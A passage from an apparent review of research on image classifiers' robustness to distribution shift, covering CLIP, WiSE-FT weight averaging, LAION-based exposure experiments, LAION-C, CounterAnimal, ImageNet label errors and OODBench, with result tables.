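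The reason fine-tuning removes the advantage is less clear. The network may forget what it learned in pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues tested this idea with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Fine-tuning lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not preserve any more effective robustness. Keeping the ImageNet categories as outputs did not help either, nor did changing the order of easy and difficult images.

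Another likely reason is that fine-tuning rewards any cue that helps on ImageNet, even if it is less useful elsewhere. CLIP's results fit this account. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only CLIP's last layer on ImageNet, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell from 5.8 points to 0.3 by the baseline above. The network can therefore lose this advantage while keeping all its earlier features, by using them in a way that suits ImageNet.

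### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to keep much of the robustness. They call it WiSE-FT. It averages each parameter of the network before and after fine-tuning:

*θ* = (1 − *α*) × *θ*₀ + *α* × *θ*₁

Here *θ*₀ stands for the parameters of the zero-shot model, *θ*₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. If a parameter is 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.50 afterwards, *α* = 0.5 gives 0.45. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either original model.

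The table shows their results for the best CLIP model, in percent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | Whole network fine-tuned | Weights averaged, *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
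| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning the whole network lowered accuracy by 12 points on ImageNet-A and 9 on ImageNet-R. It raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6 points, but this was no more than the gain on ImageNet would predict, so effective robustness fell to about zero. For someone who cares only about pictures like those in ImageNetV2, the fine-tuned model is still better than the zero-shot one.

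The averaged model was more accurate than both originals on all six test sets. On ImageNetV2, its effective robustness was about 1.8 points, much less than the zero-shot model's, but its accuracy was 9 points higher. Choosing the best *α* for each test set would have added at most about a point, so tuning *α* makes little difference.

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each category. This helps because each model tends to be more confident on the pictures it handles better. For example, suppose the zero-shot model gives a drawing of a lemon a score of 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", and the fine-tuned model gives it 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the averaged model correctly chooses "lemon". Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was usually more confident on shifted pictures,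 and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet pictures.

This explanation is incomplete when fine-tuning changes the whole network. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally produces a network that does no better than chance. Averaging seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model and ends fairly close to it, but Wortsman and colleagues did not determine the exact reason.

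Averaging is also safer than searching for good training settings. Two fine-tuning runs with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted test sets, so a researcher could not have told from ImageNet accuracy which one to use.

The method also helped beyond the ImageNet test sets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy under distribution shift by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife photographs, although the zero-shot model scored below 30% on both. It also worked on a network pretrained on JFT's labels, so it does not depend on training with captions.

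### What "diverse data" means

These studies attribute robustness to diverse training data, but they changed different things:

| Experiment | How the data became more diverse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | More categories from ImageNet | No change in effective robustness |
| Fang and colleagues | YFCC pictures in place of ImageNet pictures | Higher effective robustness |
| Andreassen and colleagues | More pictures, more categories and a new source together | Higher peak during fine-tuning |
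| Feuer and colleagues | More pictures from more sources for the same 100 categories | Much higher shifted accuracy |

Diversity in the sense of more categories has the weakest support. One sign of this is the result of Taori and colleagues. Another is that a network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 categories, averaged 53.8% on the shifted sets used by Feuer and colleagues, compared with 50.5% for the network trained on 1,000 categories. JANuS brought a much larger gain with only 100 categories.

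The number of images sometimes matters. When Andreassen and colleagues pretrained networks on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, larger fractions led to a higher peak in effective robustness, up to a point. The images were of the same kind each time, so the difference came from the size of the fraction. This does not contradict the earlier experiments with subsets of ImageNet, because JFT differs from the data used for fine-tuning and testing. More images seem to help if they contain something that the reference dataset lacks.

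The best-supported meaning is a wider range of pictures of the same things. In experiments by Feuer and colleagues, adding new sources improved accuracy under distribution shift far more than ordinary accuracy. The website itself probably doesn't matter. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both come from Flickr, but only the ImageNet pictures had been selected by annotators. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) trained CLIP models separately on several web sources, and Feuer and colleagues cite its results as evidence that robustness comparisons must control for the source.

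None of these studies measured the variety of the pictures directly. New sources may make a network more robust in general, or they may simply contain pictures like those in the shifted test sets. Feuer and colleagues found in 2022 that accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch depended heavily on the training source, with LAION and Conceptual Captions well ahead of YFCC. Both explanations would predict this result if LAION and Conceptual Captions contain more drawings than YFCC.

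## Testing models trained on web-scale data, 2023 to 2026

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch may involve little distribution shift for a model trained on web pictures, which include the art that ImageNet's builders left out. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that drawings, paintings and other renditions make up at least 7.9% of a 200-million-picture version of LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of the ImageNet training set. The LAION figure amounts to about 16 million renditions, more than twelve times the number of pictures in the whole ImageNet training set.

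The same problem affects ImageNet-C, the set of artificially damaged photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures like those in the test. Researchers have tried to separate robustness from familiarity with similar pictures by removing such pictures from the training data and building new tests.

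### Removing look-alikes from the training data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues measured how closely LAION resembles the old test sets by comparing the pictures' embeddings from an existing CLIP model. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with only 0.04% for the ImageNet training set. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69% when it had a copy.

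This does not prove that the look-alikes caused the higher accuracy. Sketches of common subjects in a plain style may be easier to classify and also more common on the web. So the team retrained CLIP without the look-alikes:

1. They removed duplicates from LAION, which left about 200 million pictures, and added the ImageNet training set with captions such as "a photo of a lemon".
2. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set.
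3. They deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one.

The team deleted 8.3 million pictures for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R, but fewer than 0.4 million for each of the other test sets. In each case, the remaining training data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. The table gives the retrained models' accuracy in percent.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
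|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| Without look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| Without look-alikes of ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
| Without look-alikes of any test set | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

A network trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as these models would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points with the look-alikes and 31 without them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that look-alikes help but explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

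### Training on photographs only

This procedure deleted a drawing only if it was very similar to a test picture, so a drawing of a different animal usually stayed. The 2023 paper itself noted that CLIP might learn to recognize drawings of dogs from photographs of dogs and drawings of cats.

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to remove all renditions from LAION. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures that keep fine texture, including realistic computer graphics, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of LAION, and kept only the pictures classified as natural with high confidence. The resulting dataset, LAION-Natural, has 57 million pictures.

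CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural did much worse on renditions than CLIP models trained on ordinary web data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that much of CLIP's success on renditions came from training on renditions, and that web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new kinds of pictures.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of exposure. When the team ran the new classifiers on the 2023 training data, from which look-alikes of all the test sets had been removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, about 12 million, were renditions. The 2023 model had therefore still learned from many drawings, even without the closest matches to the test images. Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs to have seen drawings, but not a similar drawing of the same object.

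The classifiers were strict. They kept 28% of LAION as natural, while a looser setting classified 61% as natural, so LAION-Natural also lacks many ordinary photographs. Their absence could account for part of the fall in accuracy. But in a separate check, about 5% of the pictures the classifiers labelled natural were not, so a few million ambiguous pictures or renditions may have remained in LAION-Natural and helped the model.

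"Illusion" is also too strong a word for CLIP's robustness in general. ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 consist of photographs, so exposure to drawings can't explain why CLIP does so well on ObjectNet's household objects at odd angles. The 2023 study also found that LAION was about as similar to these three test sets as ImageNet was.

### Effective robustness with two reference tests

Training data also affect effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution performance. Most studies of CLIP used ImageNet as the in-distribution test, even though CLIP had not been trained on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of in-distribution test can change which models look more robust. They compared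 networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when held-out YFCC pictures were used instead.

This happens because a model tends to score lower on a reference test that doesn't match its training data. That reduces the accuracy predicted for the shifted test, so the same actual accuracy on that test exceeds the prediction by more.

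Shi and colleagues therefore used two reference tests at once, one for each source of training data. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on them, the baseline is

logit(*β*) = *w*₁ × logit(*x*) + *w*₂ × logit(*y*) + *b*

The new baseline is a plane instead of a line. To fit it, the team trained about a hundred models for each comparison, using different amounts of data and mixtures of the two sources. LAION and YFCC have no category labels, so they made reference tests from these datasets by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories.

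The table compares ImageNet with a 15-million-picture sample of LAION. The *r*² columns show how well the baseline fits all 107 models, and the last two columns give the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

| Shifted test | *r*², ImageNet only | *r*², both references | Robustness, ImageNet only | Robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
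| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| Average | | | +6.0 | 0.0 |

For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no advantage in effective robustness over standard classifiers when the evaluation accounts for all the relevant in-distribution accuracies.

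The plane may fit partly because a model's score on the second test indicates which data it trained on. In an invented example on the logit scale, every ImageNet-trained model scores 1 lower on the web test than on ImageNet, and 2 lower on sketches. Every web-trained model scores 1 higher on the web test than on ImageNet, and the same on sketches. At the same ImageNet score, the web-trained models therefore score 2 higher on sketches. But in both groups the sketch score is the web score minus 1, so a plane fits all the models and their effective robustness, measured from that plane, is zero. With only these two groups, some plane would fit however large the advantage on sketches was, and whatever had caused it.

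The models trained on mixtures reduce this problem, because the plane has to fit them too. Larger CLIP models that the team downloaded and did not use to fit the plane are a better check. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points with the ImageNet reference to 1.3 with both references. But on ImageNet-R alone, they were still 7.5 points above the plane.

The method also depends on the two reference tests being more like each other than like the shifted test. This is doubtful when the shifted test consists of artworks, because LAION contains so many of them. Accuracy on a LAION test is partly accuracy on drawings, so it unsurprisingly predicts accuracy on other drawings. An effective robustness of zero then means that CLIP does as well on sketches as its accuracy on web pictures predicts, but CLIP is no less useful for classifying sketches. The method also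 cannot properly test the original CLIP, because it requires a sample of the training data, which OpenAI has not released.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues instead tried to make pictures that even the web would not contain. They took photographs from the ImageNet validation set, grouped them into 16 broad categories such as bird, boat and chair, and applied six distortions:

- Mosaic: a grid of other photographs, each matching the average colour of the part it replaces
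- Vertical lines: short coloured strokes in place of the picture
- Glitched: strips of the picture shifted sideways, with the colours out of line
- Luminance checkerboard: a grid of squares made alternately lighter and darker
- Geometric shapes: up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares on top of the picture
- Stickers: up to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs on top of the picture

Each distortion has five strengths. At the strongest, either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

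The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models is indirect, because nobody can search all of LAION for every distortion. Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but this is weak evidence of novelty because a familiar distortion can also make a picture unrecognizable. A statistical measure of the distance between two sets of pictures was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. LAION-C's glitch effect is modelled on a publicly available program, so some weaker examples are probably already on the web. The evidence suggests that LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but not that it is entirely new.

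Nineteen students classified distorted pictures in a dark cabin. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They earned a bonus for high accuracy. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of some of the 58 models in the study, including the large vision transformers EVA-G and EVA-02.

| | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
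|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

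Li and colleagues call this a "paradigm shift" because the best models now match or beat the best people on distorted pictures, whereas people were far ahead in earlier experiments. The change since ResNet-50 is large, but nearly all of the models' lead over people comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On the other three distortions, EVA-02 averaged 63.3% and the best people 64.0%.

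The comparison with "the best person" is also inexact. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the row combines different people's best scores. Only about six people saw each distortion, and more participants or more time might have produced a higher best score.

The pictures contain enough information for a model to score much higher. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers. Because training on the distortions raises accuracy this much, they ask others not to train on LAION-C.

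### What artificial distortions measure

The test includes pictures covered with a thousand stars and circles, which no camera produces. Li and colleagues accepted that a new test would have to look artificial, because images with realistic damage are probably on the web already. They defend the test as a stand-in for unexpected input of any kind, which deployed models do encounter.

This argument works best if success on strange distortions comes from an ability that would also help elsewhere. The sticker test gives reason to doubt that it does. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models probably classified the picture from the visible background, such as water around a fish, as Li and colleagues suggest. Such a model scores well by using the kind of shortcut that causes errors when a fish is on a kitchen table. Li and colleagues also found that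 people and models tended to make errors on different pictures, so a higher score than people's is not evidence that a model processes images more as people do.

The checkerboard is closer to ordinary life, because light through leaves or blinds also lights objects unevenly. But real shadows do not form a regular grid, so a score of 97% on the checkerboard does not prove that a model can handle them.

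LAION-C may also be less useful for choosing between models than its difficulty suggests. Across 40 models, its rank correlation with ImageNet-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that, if there are no ties, the two tests agree on which of two models is better in about 83% of pairs. In the other 17%, LAION-C's ranking may be more accurate because models are less familiar with its distortions than with ordinary blur and noise, or it may reflect an ability that nobody needs. To find out, researchers would have to check whether LAION-C predicts accuracy on new natural shifts better than ImageNet-C does. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to the older corruptions was a weak guide to robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, so there is little reason to assume that the new ones will do better.

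### Animals on unusual backgrounds

CounterAnimal, a test set that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is meant to show that CLIP models rely on backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as two groups of photographs covering 45 animals from ImageNet's categories. One group shows the animals in their usual surroundings, and the other shows them against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. Any fall in accuracy from the first group to the second is supposed to measure how much a model depends on the background.

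The main objection to CounterAnimal is that its builders divided the photographs by CLIP's accuracy. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that this separates easy pictures from hard ones, which is not the same as separating familiar backgrounds from unfamiliar ones. A polar bear on grass, for example, may also be farther from the camera or have dirtier fur. The paper estimated how much of CLIP's answer comes from the object and how much from the background, and found that the background caused only a small fraction of the errors. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that, for some models, the gaps on CounterAnimal cannot be due to backgrounds alone.

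Selection by CLIP's failures also makes it unfair to compare CLIP with other models on the set, just as ImageNet-A was unfair to ResNet-50.

Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting cut-out birds onto new scenes, provides better evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The same kinds of birds appear on both backgrounds, so differences in how hard the birds are to recognize cannot explain these gaps. But CLIP had to choose between only two groups, each named after its habitat, which probably made it rely on the background more than it would with 1,000 categories.

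CLIP may still depend on misleading cues less than other models. *From What to How* (2025) examined more than 220 kinds of failure and found that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to those caused by a cue that merely tends to accompany the object. CLIP was much worse when a category's name was ambiguous or the picture contained writing. These weaknesses come from comparing pictures with words, so a test designed for ordinary ImageNet classifiers could easily miss them.

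### Multimodal language models on ImageNet

Multimodal language models accept pictures and can answer with any text, so a researcher has to decide how to turn each answer into one of ImageNet's categories. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a 2026 conference paper, that this decision can matter more than the choice of model.

In one test, GPT-4o classified one picture from each of 625 ImageNet categories and was scored against the original labels. It got 99.6% right when it had to choose between the correct category and three random ones. It got 90.7% when the three alternatives were categories that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the correct one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 categories.

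Some models also give answers that are not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, did so for 27% of the pictures. Its accuracy was 52.8% when those answers were counted as wrong, and 62.8% when Kisel and colleagues instead matched each one to the category name with the closest meaning. When they let the model answer freely and matched all its answers this way, accuracy was 70.6%. An earlier study would have underestimated such a model's accuracy if it counted answers outside the list as errors, and overestimated it if it used random alternatives.

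The labels were another source of error. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 31,250 validation images in 625 categories, excluding most wild animal categories because identifying the animals takes expert knowledge. About 38% of the images had more than one correct label. In 9.6%, the original label was not among the correct ones, and another 4.3% showed nothing from any ImageNet category. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column covers the 1,894 images with a single new label that differs from the original.

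| Model | Original labels | New labels | Original label replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 26.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2 | 88.9 | 27.2 |
| DINOv3 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 27.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 76.7 | 37.9 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | 24.8 |

EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 were trained on ImageNet's labels. DINOv3 was trained without labels, but here it classified each picture by a vote among the 11 most similar ImageNet training images, so it also depended on ImageNet's labels. SigLIP 2 is a newer relative of CLIP, and the last three are multimodal language models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

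Corrected labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7 and put SigLIP 2 ahead of DINOv3. The models that used ImageNet's labels had apparently also learned the errors in them. EVA-02's answer matched the original label but none of the corrected ones on 5.8% of the images, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o.

The original validation set is therefore nearly useless for comparing the best classifiers. Apart from a few pairs of categories with the same meaning, a model that always named something actually in the picture would disagree with the original label on at least 9.6% of these images. EVA-02's error rate on the original labels is 9.9%, so a model could score better by reproducing more of their mistakes. The new labels aren't perfect either. The annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions while they worked, which may have influenced them. When they reviewed difficult images on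 which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, they adopted or added its answer in about half the cases.

Label errors could also distort effective robustness. Suppose that correcting ImageNet's labels raises a zero-shot model's accuracy by 3 points, as it did for SigLIP 2, but doesn't change the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models. On the line Recht and colleagues fitted, a model that gains 3 points on ImageNet is expected to gain 3.3 on ImageNetV2, so the zero-shot model's effective robustness would fall by 3.3 points if nothing else changed. But ImageNetV2 also has label errors and pictures with several objects, and correcting its labels would probably raise the model's score there too. Researchers would have to relabel both test sets to know how much of CLIP's advantage comes from errors in ImageNet's labels.

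### OODBench

For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) searched existing pictures for objects that models are likely to overlook, rather than looking for new kinds of pictures. They define an object as out of distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. A handbag at the edge of a street scene could qualify, even though handbags are common.

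The pictures came from two collections of everyday photographs and two of street scenes recorded for self-driving cars. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each picture matched the name of each object in it. An object counted as out of distribution for a model if its name scored below 0.05 or lower than the name of something else. Objects that were out of distribution for both models went into the hard group, and those that were out of distribution for only one went into the simple group. People checked samples of the result.

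The final test has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. For each object, a model has to answer whether the picture contains it and whether the picture does not contain it, so a model that always says yes gets half the questions right. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the ten models.

| Model | Ordinary objects | Simple group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
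| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

All the models did much worse on the selected objects, and most, though not Qwen2.5-VL, did worst on the hard group. Many of the errors were failures to detect an object, which could be dangerous if the object is a pedestrian.

It is less clear that a distribution shift caused the errors. CLIP and BLIP-2 will give a low score to any object that is tiny, dark or mostly hidden, because such objects are hard to see however many of them a model has trained on. The everyday photographs come from COCO and LVIS, and Lin and colleagues list COCO among the datasets that multimodal models often train on. They reply that hardly any of their selected image and object-name pairs match pairs in the training data of open models. This may well be true, since captions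 rarely mention a handbag at the edge of the picture. But the pictures themselves may still have been familiar, even if the models had not learned to connect that object with that name in such pictures.

Selecting objects that two models fail on also resembles how ImageNet-A was built, but here the choice of the two models seems to matter little. When Lin and colleagues replaced one or both with other models, the accuracy of the four models they tested on the resulting selection changed by at most 2.2 points. The selected objects are therefore hard for many models, although the size of the accuracy drop still depends on how strict the filter is.

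The wording of the question had a larger effect. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard group from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects from 92.0% to 78.1%. A difference of a few points between two models on this test is therefore weak evidence that one of them is more robust.

### Different meanings of "shifted"

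These tests disagree about what makes a picture shifted for a model trained on the web:

| Test or method | A picture is shifted if |
|---|---|
| Training without look-alikes (2023) | no training picture is closer to it than ImageNet's closest one |
| LAION-Natural (2024) | it is a rendition and the model trained only on photographs |
| Two reference tests (2023) | it comes from a different source than either set of training data |
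| LAION-C (2025) | it has a distortion that is very rare on the web |
| CounterAnimal (2024) | it shows an animal against an uncommon background |
| OODBench (2026) | CLIP or BLIP-2 fails to connect it with the name of an object in it |

A picture can count as shifted under one definition but not another. A pencil drawing of a lemon is shifted for a model trained on LAION-Natural. It may also count as shifted for the 2023 model, which had trained on millions of other drawings but not on any that closely resembled this one. The drawing would not qualify for LAION-C.

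The experiments with LAION give the best evidence about exposure because only they controlled what the models had trained on. But each one requires training a new model, which limits them to public data and fairly small models. LAION-C, CounterAnimal and OODBench can test any model, including commercial ones with secret training data, but researchers then have to assume that the pictures are unfamiliar to the model. Taking new photographs would ensure that the model had not trained on the test pictures themselves, but a new photograph of an ordinary scene, such as a lemon on a table, would still be a familiar kind of picture.
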